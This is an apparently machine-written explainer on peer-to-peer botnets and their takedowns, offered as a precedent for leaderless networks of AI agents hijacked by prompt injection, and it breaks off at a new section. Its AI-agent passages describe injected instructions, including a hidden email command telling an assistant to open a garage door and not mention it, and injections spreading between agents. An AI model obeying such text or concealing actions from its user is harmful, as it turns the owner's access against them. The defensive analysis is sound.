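# Peer-to-peer botnets and their takedowns as precedent for leaderless networks of hijacked AI agents

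## What is a botnet, and is one without a central server also without a leader?

A botnet is a network of computers that run the same malicious software, usually without their owners' knowledge, and that an outsider can direct as a group. Each infected machine is a bot. The person or group that issues the orders is the operator, often called the "botmaster" in technical literature. Command and control (C2) is the channel that carries orders to the bots and results back. Criminals have used botnets to send spam, steal bank passwords, mine cryptocurrency and knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic (a denial-of-service attack). The largest botnets have included more than a million machines.

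The usual definitions of a botnet include a controller. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Russian National Who Operated Kelihos Botnet Pleads Guilty* (2018) describes a botnet as infected computers under a third party's control, and *Analysis of a “/0” Stealth Scan from a Botnet* (Dainotti, King and colleagues, 2012) describes machines that have fallen under the control of "a single entity". Some botnets have no central server, which changes how orders travel, but in nearly every known case a leader still issues them.

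### Orders from a central server

In the simplest botnet, every bot gets its instructions from the same server or one of a handful. Srizbi, a spam botnet that appeared in 2007, worked this way. *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009) estimated that between 210,000 and 275,000 infected machines were active on any one day in April 2008. Press reports at the time put its capacity at 60 billion messages a day, when worldwide spam totalled about 100 billion.

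A single company, McColo, hosted Srizbi's servers, and on 11 November 2008 the two providers that connected McColo to the internet cut it off. Spam fell by half or more that day. Srizbi had accounted for 30 to 45 percent of the spam sent to a company in Tokyo, whose mail Mori and colleagues logged, in the spring and summer of 2008, but accounted for 2 to 8 percent in the first three months of 2009.

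The shutdown left the computers infected. Hines (2008), in *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover*, reported that the security firm FireEye had seen more than 450,000 stranded bots still trying to reach servers that were no longer there. About two weeks after the shutdown, a newer version of Srizbi was sending spam again, though it never spread as widely as the old one, which never returned. A central server is therefore a weak point, because whoever seizes or disconnects it takes the bots away from their operator for as long as the operator has no other way to reach them.

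### Orders that the bots relay but an operator issues

Some operators responded by taking the server out of the path. In a peer-to-peer botnet each bot keeps a short list of other members, its peer list, and exchanges orders with them. The operator needs to reach only a few bots, and the rest pass the order along. Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, in *SoK*, a study of the peer-to-peer botnets that emerged between 2007 and 2012, point out that such a network has no single point of failure, so the method that silenced Srizbi has nothing to aim at. (Some of these botnets kept central servers for side jobs such as collecting stolen data, but the operator could use the relay to direct bots to replacements.)

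In Storm, Gameover Zeus and Sality, the bots relayed commands from a human operator. The evidence for Storm comes from a court case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Peter Levashov controlled and operated it, along with two later peer-to-peer botnets, Waledac and Kelihos. The Department's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* describes infected computers that fetched commands from one another and sent stolen banking credentials to the criminals in control. A grand jury charged Evgeniy Bogachev as an administrator of that network. The charge is not a conviction, but nobody involved in the case supposed that the botnet ran without a human operator.

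Sality is the most instructive of them because it came closest to looking leaderless. It relied on no central command server, spread by attaching itself to program files without any effort from its operator, and lasted for more than two decades. Yet the timing of some of its attacks is hard to explain unless a person was directing it. The security company CrowdStrike, which helped to cut Sality off from its operator in August 2026, describes two such attacks in *Peer Pressure* (2026). On 25 February 2022, one day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the botnet began to flood a Ukrainian web forum where people were discussing the offensive against Kharkiv. In September 2023 it attacked a Russian cryptocurrency exchange with a program that somebody had compiled seconds before uploading it. CrowdStrike suspects patriotism in the first case and a personal grievance in the second, but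 those motives are guesses.

The same goes for a larger operation that Dainotti and colleagues observed in February 2011. Over 12 days, Sality bots at about 3 million internet addresses searched what seems to have been the entire address space for servers that handle internet telephone calls, dividing the work with little overlap. Dainotti and colleagues class this as a scan under the botmaster's explicit command. Because such a scan could easily be mistaken for self-organisation among the bots, coordination on that scale is weak evidence of whether a leader exists.

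### No operator at all

Nobody issued orders to the machines infected by Code-Red, a worm that spread among web servers running Microsoft software in July 2001. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. According to CAIDA, an internet-measurement group at the University of California, San Diego, each copy of Code-Red checked the date on its machine's clock. From the 1st to the 19th of the month, it probed other addresses for new machines to infect. From the 20th to the 28th, it directed a flood of traffic at the White House website. The infected machines would all attack the same target on the same day, without exchanging messages or receiving a signal, because they carried the same instructions and each checked the date.

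This counts as acting together without a leader, but in a very rigid way. Code-Red's author had made all the decisions in advance, and the infected machines could not revise them. SpaceDaily reported that the attack failed because the White House webmaster changed the server's numeric address and the copies kept aiming at the old one. The copies could not correct an earlier flaw either. In the first version, every copy generated the same "random" list of addresses to probe, so the infected machines kept probing the same targets and the worm spread slowly. Fixing this took a new variant, which appeared on 19 July. It generated a different list on each machine and infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours.

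A leaderless network is one whose members act together without anyone issuing orders. A network can lack a central server and still have a leader, as Sality did. Code-Red was leaderless only because its whole plan fit into a few lines about dates.

### Signatures and firewalls

Two pieces of ordinary internet machinery shaped how peer-to-peer botnets worked and how defenders could fight them.

The first is the digital signature, which lets a bot check that an order came from the operator, no matter who passed it on. The operator keeps a secret key, and every bot carries a matching public key that can check signatures but cannot make them. In RSA, the scheme that Sality and Gameover Zeus used, the public key is a pair of numbers, *n* and *e*, and the secret key is a third number, *d*. The operator reduces the order to a number *h*, its fingerprint, raises *h* to the power *d*, divides by *n*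 and keeps the remainder, *s*, as the signature. The bot raises *s* to the power *e*, divides by *n*, and checks that the remainder is *h*. With toy values of *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, an order with fingerprint 2 gets the signature 29, because 2⁷ is 128, which leaves 29 when divided by 33. The bot then computes 29³, which is 24,389 and leaves 2 when divided by 33. Anyone who alters the order changes the fingerprint, and the check fails. Forging a signature requires *d*, and working out *d* requires splitting *n* into its prime factors, which is easy for 33 but far beyond ordinary means for the 1,024-bit and 2,048-bit numbers that these botnets used.

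Storm's commands were not signed, and in 2008 researchers showed that anybody could push a program onto its bots and run it. If bots check for signatures, defenders cannot simply broadcast an order to stop or uninstall. This protection has gaps. Rossow and colleagues note that a recorded Gameover Zeus command would still pass the check if someone sent it again. But if bots accept new orders only when they are signed with one secret key, whoever holds that key is the botnet's leader, even if the orders pass through many other machines on the way.

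The second piece is the firewall, together with the home or office router that lets many machines share one internet address. When a computer behind such a router contacts an outside machine, the router records the contact and lets the reply in. It drops messages that arrive unprompted, so outside machines can't start a connection. Among the peer-to-peer bots that Rossow and colleagues found by querying the networks, 60 to 87 percent were behind such barriers. The reachable minority, which CrowdStrike calls super peers, therefore has to carry most of the relay traffic. Defenders also have trouble reaching the bots behind these barriers. In the larger of Sality's two networks, Rossow and colleagues found 22,351 addresses in a day by asking bot after bot for its peer list, and 912,090 by placing their own machine in the network and waiting for bots to contact it.

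### AI agents as machines that an intruder can direct

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions with tools such as files, email or a web browser. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the agent receives a request from its user, reasons about it, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats until it has no more calls to make. Some agents run in a company's data centre, while others, such as the open-source assistant OpenClaw, typically run on the user's own computer and use a larger model hosted elsewhere, according to Axios' *The bot population bomb*.

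Everything the agent reads in this loop reaches the model as text, which makes the agent vulnerable to prompt injection. In this attack, someone places text where an agent will read it, worded so that the agent follows it as an instruction. It works because language models cannot reliably tell instructions they should trust from those they should not, according to *ECLIPSE* (2026). In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the agent's own input. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves it in a web page, document or message that the agent reads while working for someone else.

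*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes an attack from a public competition in which an ordinary email ends with what looks like the automatic transcript of a voice memo, asking the assistant to open the garage door and not to mention the memo. Attempts that hid the command in similarly innocent-looking material succeeded 3.4 percent of the time, over about 103,000 tries. That rate is low for someone trying to break into one particular house, but it is more worrying if thousands of agents can read the same text on a page. However, it is an average over many different attempts, so we can't use it to estimate what share of agents would obey any single text. Other set-ups give much higher rates. In the multi-agent system that *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested, instructions in the data returned by an outside web service worked 44 percent of the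 time.

A hijacked agent is a legitimate agent that follows an intruder's instructions while still running on its owner's account. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes an attack in which hidden text on a web page led an agent to buy NVIDIA shares when it had been told to buy Microsoft. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and Wu, 2026) reports more than 70 such vulnerabilities in commercial products, all confirmed by the vendors.

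The owner of a hijacked agent usually loses more than the owner of an infected computer. The agent may already have the owner's passwords and permission to send mail or spend money, so the intruder does not have to steal them. The owner also pays for each call the agent makes to the language model. Axios calls running swarms of agents expensive, which gives an intruder a reason to use other people's agents.

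An infected computer contains a program that should not be there, which a defender can look for, whereas a hijacked agent may contain only its normal software and a few sentences of text. The two can also overlap. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) considers attackers who use injected text to get an agent to compromise the machine it runs on, and then gather such machines into a botnet for mining cryptocurrency or denial of service. These attackers use the agent only to gain access to the machine, and the result is a conventional botnet, presumably with the usual kind of operator.

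The less familiar possibility is that the agents themselves become the network and act together without a controller. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) says that injected instructions can pass from one agent to the next through their normal messages, and that the affected agents can then act in a coordinated way. If so, they might be less rigid than Code-Red. An agent instructed to keep a website offline could, in principle, look up the site's new address.

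Restarting a computer removed Code-Red, although an unpatched machine could catch it again within hours. Injected text may survive a restart if it sits in a mailbox or memory file that the agent will read again. Most botnet takedowns aim to cut off the operator, which would achieve nothing against a network that has none.

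## How did peer-to-peer botnets pass on orders?

A newly infected computer in a peer-to-peer botnet has no server at a fixed address to contact, so it has to find other members and get the operator's current orders through them. Storm, Gameover Zeus and Sality each did this differently, which affected what defenders could block and how exposed the operator was.

### Storm and a borrowed index

Storm spread by email. In *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets*, Holz, Steiner and colleagues (2008) date the first message they know of to 29 December 2006. It offered best wishes for 2007 and had a copy of the program attached. Once running, the program joined Overnet, a file-sharing network. Overnet's software, eDonkey2000, had officially shut down in early 2006, but ordinary users were still on the network.

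Overnet was a distributed hash table, an index split among its users' computers. Each computer picked a random 128-bit number as its identifier, and each item in the index had a 128-bit number called its key. In the standard design, the entry for a key sits on the computer whose identifier is closest to it. Overnet put copies on twenty computers, some with identifiers further from the key, because machines were constantly leaving the network. To look up an entry, a computer had to find machines with identifiers close to the key, starting with the addresses of only a small part of the network.

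Overnet measures how close two identifiers are, regardless of geography, with XOR, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Holz and colleagues give the example of 1011 and 0111, which differ in the first two digits and agree in the last two, so the distance between them is 1100, or 12 in decimal. A difference in the first digit adds 8 to the distance and a difference in the last adds only 1, so two identifiers are close when they begin with the same digits.

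Suppose that computer 1011 is looking for the key 0111. Its contacts are 1000, 1110 and 0010, which lie at distances of 15, 9 and 5 from the key. It sends its query to 0010, the closest, and gets back two new addresses, 0101 and 0110, at distances of 2 and 1. It then queries 0110, and if no closer machine comes back, the search is over. Each step usually matches at least one more leading digit, which halves the part of the network still to be searched. Twenty halvings are enough to narrow a million machines down to one. The method works because each computer keeps many contacts near its own identifier and a few in every more distant region. (On the real network a computer queried three contacts at once, in case some had gone offline.)

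Storm's author used this index as a meeting place. Each bot set its clock by an internet time service, then put the date and a random number from 0 to 31 into a formula that produced a key. The operator could calculate the day's 32 possible keys in advance and leave entries under them for the bots to find. Holz and colleagues describe the controller as publishing at these keys, but in their measurements the publishing machines were bots with public internet addresses, presumably acting for the operator.

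The entry a bot found under the key looked like the name and size of a video file. It contained two numbers, from which the bot apparently calculated the address of a control machine, though Holz and colleagues could not reconstruct the calculation. The bot then connected directly to that machine, which sent it a four-byte number. The bot combined this number by XOR with a secret constant stored in its program and sent back the result. Only if the result was correct did the control machine send orders, such as a spam template with a list of addresses, or a website to flood with traffic.

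Storm's index therefore directed bots to the operator's machines, while the orders came from a second tier of control machines. This made Storm less decentralised than its reputation suggests. Defenders still had no fixed address to block, because an operator who lost one control machine could advertise another. The bots were also hard to distinguish from Overnet's other users. Holz and colleagues counted 45,000 to 80,000 computers on Overnet at any one time, but could identify only 5,000 to 6,000 a day as certainly infected, because those computers published odd file names. About as many computers were publishing ordinary files.

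The scheme was weak because anyone with a copy of Storm could learn the keys. Holz and colleagues ran the program repeatedly on a test machine, wiping the machine each time, and recorded what the program searched for. They collected all 32 keys for a day without understanding the formula, and could get keys for future days by setting the clock forward. One copy did not reveal every key, since about 1,000 were in use each day, which suggests that many versions of Storm were running at once. But Overnet did not check who published under a key, so defenders could publish there too.

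In October 2007, newer versions of Storm began moving to their own network, which Holz and colleagues call Stormnet. It worked like Overnet, except that the bots scrambled each message with a 40-byte key. This kept ordinary file-sharers out, so every machine on the network was a bot and researchers no longer had to tell the two apart. Over the following winter, the researchers counted between 5,000 and 40,000 bots online at a time.

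### Gossip in Gameover Zeus

The first versions of Zeus, a program for stealing bank passwords, took orders from central servers. *Highly resilient peer-to-peer botnets are here* (Andriesse, Rossow and colleagues) describes the peer-to-peer version of September 2011 as an apparent effort to withstand the routine tracking and blocking of those servers. In March 2012 Microsoft won a court order to seize 147 domain names and some servers used by Zeus and two similar programs. The seizure had no effect on the peer-to-peer version, according to *The Lifecycle of Peer to Peer (Gameover) ZeuS* (Stone-Gross, 2012).

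Gameover Zeus had no shared index. Each bot stored the addresses of up to 150 others and contacted these neighbours every 30 minutes, partly to check whether they had a newer copy of the program or its configuration file. If one did, the bot could download the new file, check the operator's signature, and later supply the file to other bots. In this method, which engineers call gossip, no machine needs a map of the network, because an update that reaches a few bots spreads through their neighbours to the rest. Gameover Zeus used XOR distance only to choose which addresses a bot sent, at most ten at a time, when another bot requested new neighbours.

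The configuration file was in effect a standing order, listing the websites to watch and the false forms to insert into them. In an example from Stone-Gross, a department store's real web page, when viewed on an infected computer, included an extra box asking for personal details. When the victim clicked "Verify", the program encrypted the answers and sent them to another infected computer.

That computer was a proxy bot, one of a changing set of infected machines that passed stolen data on to the operators' collection servers. The bots learned the proxies' locations from one another. The messages that appointed a proxy carried a signature, which prevented a rival thief from appointing his own machine and collecting the stolen passwords. This arrangement hid the operators well, because someone who examined a victim's computer would find it exchanging data with other victims' computers, while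 the collection servers were at least one step further back.

Two more features made the network hard to disturb. The bots blocked any internet address that contacted them too often, so Rossow and colleagues had to map the network more slowly. And if a bot went seven days without updating itself or its configuration, it turned to a backup channel, first trying a set of addresses built into the program. If those failed, it used the date to generate a list of domain names, each a string of 32 to 48 random-looking characters with one of six endings such as .com or .ru, and tried them in random order to get a new peer list. Rossow and colleagues put the list at 1,000 names a week, while Stone-Gross had earlier given 1,000 a day. Either way, the operators could run the same calculation and needed to register only one of the names, while defenders had to deal with all of them.

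Between 25 April and 11 July 2012, Stone-Gross counted 678,205 different bots in Gameover Zeus's peer lists, but could connect to only 14.7 percent of them. The botnet could pass on orders without central servers, but its operators had to recruit new bots continually to keep the numbers up. They did this by renting Cutwail, a spam botnet, to send false invoices and order confirmations with links to malicious websites.

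### Sality's numbered instructions

Sality did both. Its author added a peer-to-peer component in late 2007 or 2008, when the malware was about five years old. Until then, each copy had contained the web addresses from which it downloaded further malicious programs. Defenders could block those addresses, which made new infections useless to the operator. *Sality* (Falliere, 2011) presents the new component as the malware author's remedy for this.

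The bots now exchanged the web addresses among themselves, in a signed and numbered list called a URL pack. On 14 April 2011 the operator's latest pack on the larger of Sality's two networks was number 147. A bot that still had number 146 would contact a super peer and send its pack number. If the super peer had number 147, it returned the whole pack. The bot checked the signature and made sure that 147 was higher than 146, then downloaded and ran whatever was at the listed addresses. If the super peer had only number 145, the bot sent it number 146.

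Orders could therefore travel in both directions along a connection that only one side could open. Even a computer behind a home router could deliver a new pack to every super peer on its list. Sality's bots also ignored any pack whose number was not higher than their own, which protected them against replays of recorded orders. Gameover Zeus would still accept such replays.

Every 40 minutes, each bot went through its whole list of up to 1,000 super peers. The operator could therefore spread a new pack by giving it to a few super peers. Any bot with one of those machines on its list would normally get the pack within 40 minutes, then pass it on to other super peers that didn't have it yet.

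The same round of calls tested whether the super peers were still working. Each bot kept a score for every machine on its list, raised it by one after a correct reply, lowered it after a missing or faulty reply, and eventually dropped machines with bad scores. The bots did not exchange these scores, so colluding machines could not raise a newcomer's score, and the newcomer had to answer each bot correctly and repeatedly. Rossow and colleagues found that bots recommended only high-scoring machines to others, and that an established entry was very hard to displace. They judged the design extremely resilient, although they found a flaw that let them overwrite some entries.

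The scores measured only good behaviour, so, as CrowdStrike points out, any publicly reachable machine that followed the protocol could join as a full member. Sality's bots checked carefully that an order came from the operator, but they had no way to check whether the machine delivering it was infected. Rossow and colleagues regard this as a general weakness of peer-to-peer botnets, because checking members securely would require a central authority, which the design is meant to avoid.

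Sality was also hard to count. Super peers exchanged only the addresses of publicly reachable machines, so a computer behind a router never appeared on any peer list. By requesting peer addresses, Symantec collected about 12,000 in two days, and it assumed that the whole botnet was at least ten times as large. Rossow and colleagues later got a far higher count from a machine they planted, which suggests that a factor of ten was too low, even though a home computer can use several addresses in a day and be counted more than once.

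Sality spread by infecting program files on every drive from B: to Z: and in shared folders on the local network. It also put an infected copy of Windows Calculator or Minesweeper on USB sticks and external drives, set to start when somebody plugged the drive in. It copied its current peer list into each infected file, so the next computer to run the file had up to 1,000 peers to try. If the list was empty, Sality stopped infecting files because, Falliere explains, there was little value in spreading copies that could not connect to the network and fetch further programs.

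None of this needed the operator, so it could probably go on for years after the operator gave up. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, reports that devices infected with Mozi, a later peer-to-peer botnet, still exchange messages and spread the infection even though its maintainers are gone.

This independence had a drawback for Sality's author. According to CrowdStrike, the operator could not repair the protocol, because an updated version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files and would have split the botnet instead of improving it. Falliere's history fits this. Version 4, which appeared in late 2010, had better security and its own signing key, but it formed a separate network that was still much smaller than version 3's in mid-2011. Both networks lasted until the takedown of August 2026.

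The web addresses in the packs often belonged to hacked legitimate sites. The operator's control depended on the secret key that signed the packs. Falliere suggests that the malware's author may have abandoned version 2 because that key had leaked, which would have let someone else take over the network by issuing their own numbered packs.

### Which botnets had no central servers?

Rossow and colleagues compared eight peer-to-peer botnet families that appeared between 2006 and 2011. They classed three, Nugache, Sality and ZeroAccess, as purely peer-to-peer. The other five were hybrids, which also used central servers. In the table below, "pull" means a bot requested new orders from its neighbours, and "push" means a bot sent them on without waiting for a request.

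| Family | First seen | How orders spread | Type | Signed orders | Backup channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nugache | Early 2006 | Gossip, push | Pure | Yes | Central server |
| Storm | January 2007 | Index lookup, pull | Hybrid | No | None |
| Sality (peer-to-peer version) | Early 2008 | Gossip, pull | Pure | Yes | None |
| Waledac | December 2008 | Gossip, pull | Hybrid | No | Domain name that moved among infected machines |
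| ZeroAccess | Mid-2009 | Gossip, pull | Pure | Yes | None |
| Kelihos | Late 2010 | Gossip, pull | Hybrid | Yes | Domain name that moved among infected machines |
| Miner | August 2011 | Gossip, pull | Hybrid | No | Central server |
| Gameover Zeus | September 2011 | Gossip, push and pull | Hybrid | Yes | Generated domain names |

Storm was the only family to use an index, where bots look up their orders. Academic research on peer-to-peer botnets had concentrated on that design, as Rossow and colleagues note, while criminals had moved to gossip, in which bots pass orders from peer to peer. Pulling, in which a bot asks its peers for new orders, suited the many bots behind routers and firewalls because they have to make the first contact themselves.

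All three pure families signed their orders, and the three families that did not were hybrids. Eight cases are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern makes sense because a Storm bot got its orders directly from a control machine, while a Sality bot got them from another infected computer and could verify them only by their signature. The botnets that went furthest in removing the server therefore depended most heavily on a signing key that only the operator held.

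"Pure" also describes only the main route for a botnet's orders. Nugache's bots could fall back on a central server. One of the programs that ZeroAccess downloaded tracked all the bots through central servers, and most of the programs that Sality distributed reported to their own servers. To make money from a botnet, an operator usually needed to collect data from it, such as stolen passwords or a count of working machines, and the simplest way was to have the data sent to one place.

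### Peer-to-peer as a second route

Rossow and colleagues left two well-known botnets, Conficker.C and TDL4, out of their comparison because both used peer-to-peer messages only as a backup. Several recent botnets also use more than one method. Bitsight's *Ransomware with a Twizt* describes a version of the Phorpiex botnet whose bots check in with ordinary servers and also exchange lists of active peers. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) reports that the company and its partners struck all four of a botnet's command channels at the same moment.

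TuxBot v3 Evolution has six. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, obtained its full source code, which a developer had written with heavy use of a language model. TuxBot infects routers, cameras and similar devices and normally takes orders from a central server. If that fails, the code provides five alternatives:

- gossip between bots, with signed commands
- generated domain names, 20 a day
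- instructions hidden in the records of the domain name system
- an internet chat channel
- regular visits to a web page

The first three channels, including the peer-to-peer one, worked in the version that Unit 42 examined. The chat channel and the web page did not, because the developer had changed one byte of the key that unscrambles the program's stored text without rescrambling the existing entries to match. Nine entries, including the addresses for both channels, came out as gibberish. Unit 42 repaired the chat channel with a few prompts to a language model, and considers it highly likely that the criminals have a corrected version. The repaired channel would accept orders from anyone who knew where to find it, whereas the peer-to-peer channel still required the operator's signature.

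This evidence shows what the code can do, but not how well the peer-to-peer channel would keep working across thousands of cheap devices that go on and offline. One of the programs Unit 42 analysed was a development build whose server address pointed back to the computer it was running on.

In February 2026, the operators of the Kimwolf botnet tried a different command channel, the Invisible Internet Project (I2P), and it went badly. Kimwolf had infected millions of television boxes, digital picture frames and routers since late 2025, and its operators wanted a channel that defenders could not easily shut down. I2P is a volunteer network that passes encrypted messages through several computers to hide both sender and receiver, so an operator could send orders without revealing where they came from.

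On 3 February, I2P users began to complain that a flood of new machines was making the network unusable. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Kimwolf's operators admitted the same day, in their own chat channel, that they had accidentally disrupted I2P while trying to connect 700,000 bots to it. Lance James, who founded I2P, said it normally has 15,000 to 20,000 devices a day, so by the operators' figure the bots would have outnumbered the usual devices by at least 35 to one. I2P users reported tens of thousands of new machines, which was still enough to swamp a network of that size. About a week later, I2P was running at roughly half its usual capacity.

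The plan resembled Storm's use of Overnet nearly twenty years before, when bots mixed with the legitimate users of somebody else's network. Overnet kept working even though the bots that Holz and colleagues could identify were about as numerous as the ordinary users who published files, but Kimwolf was far too big for the network it tried to hide in.

Benjamin Brundage, whose company Synthient tracks the botnet, told Krebs on Security that the operators were experimenting with I2P and Tor, a similar network, as backup channels, and probably did not want to bring I2P down. He also said they seemed to have alienated some of their more competent developers. That same week, the operators had lost more than 600,000 bots through a beginner's mistake.

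## How can defenders break up a network that has no central server?

Rossow and colleagues trace every attack on a peer-to-peer botnet to two weaknesses. Bots have to cooperate with other machines, because otherwise they would never receive orders. They also cannot check whether another machine is really infected, as in Sality. A defender who has reverse-engineered the program and learned its message format can therefore join the network, behave like any other member and hand out false addresses.

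### The botnet as a graph

Rossow and colleagues model a botnet as a directed graph, *G* = (*V*, *E*), where *V* is the set of machines and *E* is a set of arrows between them. An arrow (*u*, *v*) runs from machine *u* to machine *v* if *u* has *v*'s address on its peer list. The direction matters because one machine may list another without being listed in return. For example, thousands of bots may list a super peer that lists only a few of them.

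The machines in *V* fall into three groups. Routable machines accept connections from outside. Non-routable machines, which sit behind routers or firewalls, can start connections but not accept them. Unreachable machines can do neither, usually because they are switched off, but their addresses remain on other machines' lists.

A machine's out-degree is the number of arrows leaving it, which the bot program normally limits by capping the peer list. Its in-degree is the number of arrows pointing to it, or how many other machines list it. A machine with a high in-degree has more influence over how orders spread. A defender who joins the network gains nothing until some bot lists the defender's machine, because a machine with an in-degree of zero has no influence. Defenders change the graph by adding, deleting, or replacing arrows.

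### Crawlers and sensors

Defenders need to map the connections between bots before they can change them. A crawler is a program that starts with a few addresses from a captured bot, requests the peer list of each machine, and adds any new addresses to its own list until it finds no more. *Reliable Recon in Adversarial Peer-to-Peer Botnets* (Andriesse, Rossow and Bos, 2015) illustrates the limits of crawling with an example of five bots. The crawler can query only *a* and *b*, because *c*, *d* and *e* are not routable. It can learn of those three only from the peer lists of *a* and *b*, and it cannot check whether the addresses are still good. Neither list includes *e*, so the crawler never finds it.

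A sensor is a machine that defenders place in the network and advertise until enough bots add it to their peer lists. It then waits for bots to contact it. Bots behind routers do so during regular checks of their peers, and the connection they open often lets the sensor send requests back to them.

Rossow and colleagues ran both methods for 24 hours in November 2012. They had planted the sensors three weeks earlier so they had time to become popular.

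| Network | Addresses the crawler collected | Addresses that answered the crawler | Addresses that contacted the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sality version 3 | 22,351 | 8,244 | 912,090 |
| Sality version 4 | 2,113 | 846 | 95,809 |
| Gameover Zeus | 63,976 | 8,306 | 193,495 |
| ZeroAccess version 2 (largest of four networks) | 350,436 | 88,804 | 443,039 |

The sensor found 41 times as many addresses as the crawler for Sality version 3, but only 1.3 times as many for ZeroAccess. The gap is large for Sality because its peer lists contain only super peers, and each bot gives out just one of them per request, chosen at random, so a crawler has to query the same bot repeatedly. The gap is smaller for ZeroAccess because its bots list any address they receive, including those of machines behind routers. Some of these addresses are junk, though, and about a quarter of those the crawler collected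 never contacted the sensor.

The sensor counted addresses, and some computers used several in a day, so its count can exceed the number of machines. Gameover Zeus gives each bot a fixed identifier, so its addresses can be matched to individual bots. The 193,495 Gameover Zeus addresses belonged to about 140,000 identifiers, and 19 percent of the identifiers appeared at more than one address within a day. Sality bots do not normally exchange identifiers, so the number of machines has to be estimated. If their addresses changed at the same rate, the 912,090 Sality addresses would represent roughly 660,000 machines, which is still about thirty times the crawler's total.

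Crawling can also greatly overcount a botnet. Holz and colleagues could give only wide bounds for Storm's size while its bots shared Overnet with ordinary users. Even after Storm moved to its own network, Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues report in *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem* (2008), a day's crawl would find more than 900,000 identifiers and more than 300,000 addresses, when the true number of bots was probably below 40,000. Changing addresses, machines that had gone offline, and false members added by researchers and unknown outsiders all inflated the count.

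Kanich and colleagues could recognise many of the impostors because of a mistake in Storm. Its program was supposed to pick a random 128-bit identifier, but the formula it used could produce only 32,767 different ones. Any machine with another identifier was not a real bot. (For the same reason, real bots sometimes had to share an identifier, so identifiers were useless for counting them.)

*Storm* (Enright, Voelker and colleagues, 2008) describes how crowded the botnet became with researchers. At a conference, researchers joked that it would eventually shrink to a handful of real bots, with an army of researchers still fighting over them. Some machines on the network answered every query with invented peers, and others directed searches to the wrong part of the network. Traffic from Chinese addresses overwhelmed the group's crawler. The group blocked those addresses, but the flood resumed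 from new ones a few hours later.

### How operators can spot the defenders

Operators have reason to look for crawlers and sensors, and defenders' carelessness has made them easier to find. Andriesse and colleagues placed 512 sensors in Gameover Zeus and 64 in Sality and looked for machines that behaved oddly. They found 21 crawlers in Gameover Zeus and 11 in Sality, run by security companies, academic researchers and emergency response teams, and all of them had flaws that gave them away. Real Sality bots choose a new port, the number that marks one end of a connection, for each exchange, but ten of the eleven Sality crawlers never changed theirs. Some of the Zeus crawlers used the name of a company or an analyst as their bot identifier.

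Correcting these errors would not be enough to hide a crawler, because it contacts far more machines than a bot does. Andriesse and colleagues wrote a detector that looks only for this difference and tested it on a day of traffic recorded by their sensors. At its best setting, it caught all 18 crawlers active that day with no false alarms. To have an even chance of escaping, a crawler had to contact no more than one bot in sixteen. It would then find only 38 percent of the Gameover Zeus bots, or 27 percent of the Sality bots, that a full crawl would find.

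Sensors were harder to identify because some real bots are just as popular. Andriesse and colleagues traced sensors in Zeus to ten organisations, mainly through the sensors' faulty replies, but could not find any in Sality.

No botnet in the study ran such a detector. Gameover Zeus relied on its automatic blocking and on a blacklist of addresses that its operators chose by hand. The operators responded to sinkholing attempts with denial-of-service attacks. The *Review of Advanced Monitoring Mechanisms in Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Botnets* (2022) recommends using crawlers and sensors together, but says botnets may one day block both.

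### Partitioning and sinkholing

Partitioning means deleting arrows from the graph until orders can no longer cross from one part to another. How much work this takes depends on how the bots pass on orders. If they push orders to their neighbours, defenders can erase the peer list of the machine where the orders start. If they pull orders, defenders have to find every bot that contacts that machine and remove the machine from each bot's peer list.

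In sinkholing, defenders replace the entries in each bot's peer list with the addresses of their own machines, called sinkholes. The attack is complete when every live bot lists at least one sinkhole and no other routable machine, so that the sinkholes act as a central server for the botnet.

A small example shows how this can reach machines that the defenders cannot contact. Suppose that a botnet has six bots, each with two addresses on its list. A, B and C are routable, while D, E and F are behind routers. S is the sinkhole. In each round:

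- The defender overwrites one genuine address with S on each of the lists of A, B and C, working from left to right.
- D, E and F each contact the first machine on their list, which replies with the second address on its own list. The bot deletes the machine it has just contacted and adds the new address at the end.

To keep the example short, A, B and C only answer requests, and S always replies with its own address.

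| Bot | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | S, C | S, S | S, S |
| B | C, A | S, A | S, S | S, S |
| C | A, B | S, B | S, S | S, S |
| D | A, B | B, C | C, S | S, S |
| E | B, C | C, A | A, S | S, S |
| F | C, A | A, B | B, S | S, S |

After the first round, D, E and F have not yet received the sinkhole's address. D contacted A, for example, but A's second entry was still C. In the second round every reply is S, and in the third the last genuine addresses disappear. The defender never contacted D, E or F first. If the defender had stopped after one round, those three would have kept cycling through A, B and C indefinitely.

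The example also shows why sinkholes have to stay online. If a seventh bot, G, were switched off during the attack and came back with A and B on its list, it would need two more rounds to end up with only S. In the first round it would contact A, so any order an operator had given A could still reach G.

If the defender had written a dead address in place of S, the six bots would still have lost touch with each other. But D, E and F would have no machine to contact, and the defender could not reach them again to count them or tell their owners. Partitioning loses the record a sinkhole keeps of which machines are infected and when each was last active, so Rossow and colleagues regard it as a last resort. Its advantage is that the operator has no sinkhole to attack.

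Researchers tested partitioning on live botnets, but only against single bots. They isolated the targeted bot in every botnet they tested. Non-routable bots, which other bots cannot contact directly, could stay cut off for good if they had no backup channel. Routable bots recovered quickly because other bots still listed them, contacted them and gave them new addresses. Defenders would therefore have to isolate almost the whole network at once.

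Neither method depends on who wrote the messages the bots exchange, so in principle both would work on a network without an operator. But they would not have worked against Code-Red, because its copies exchanged no messages.

### One machine with many identities

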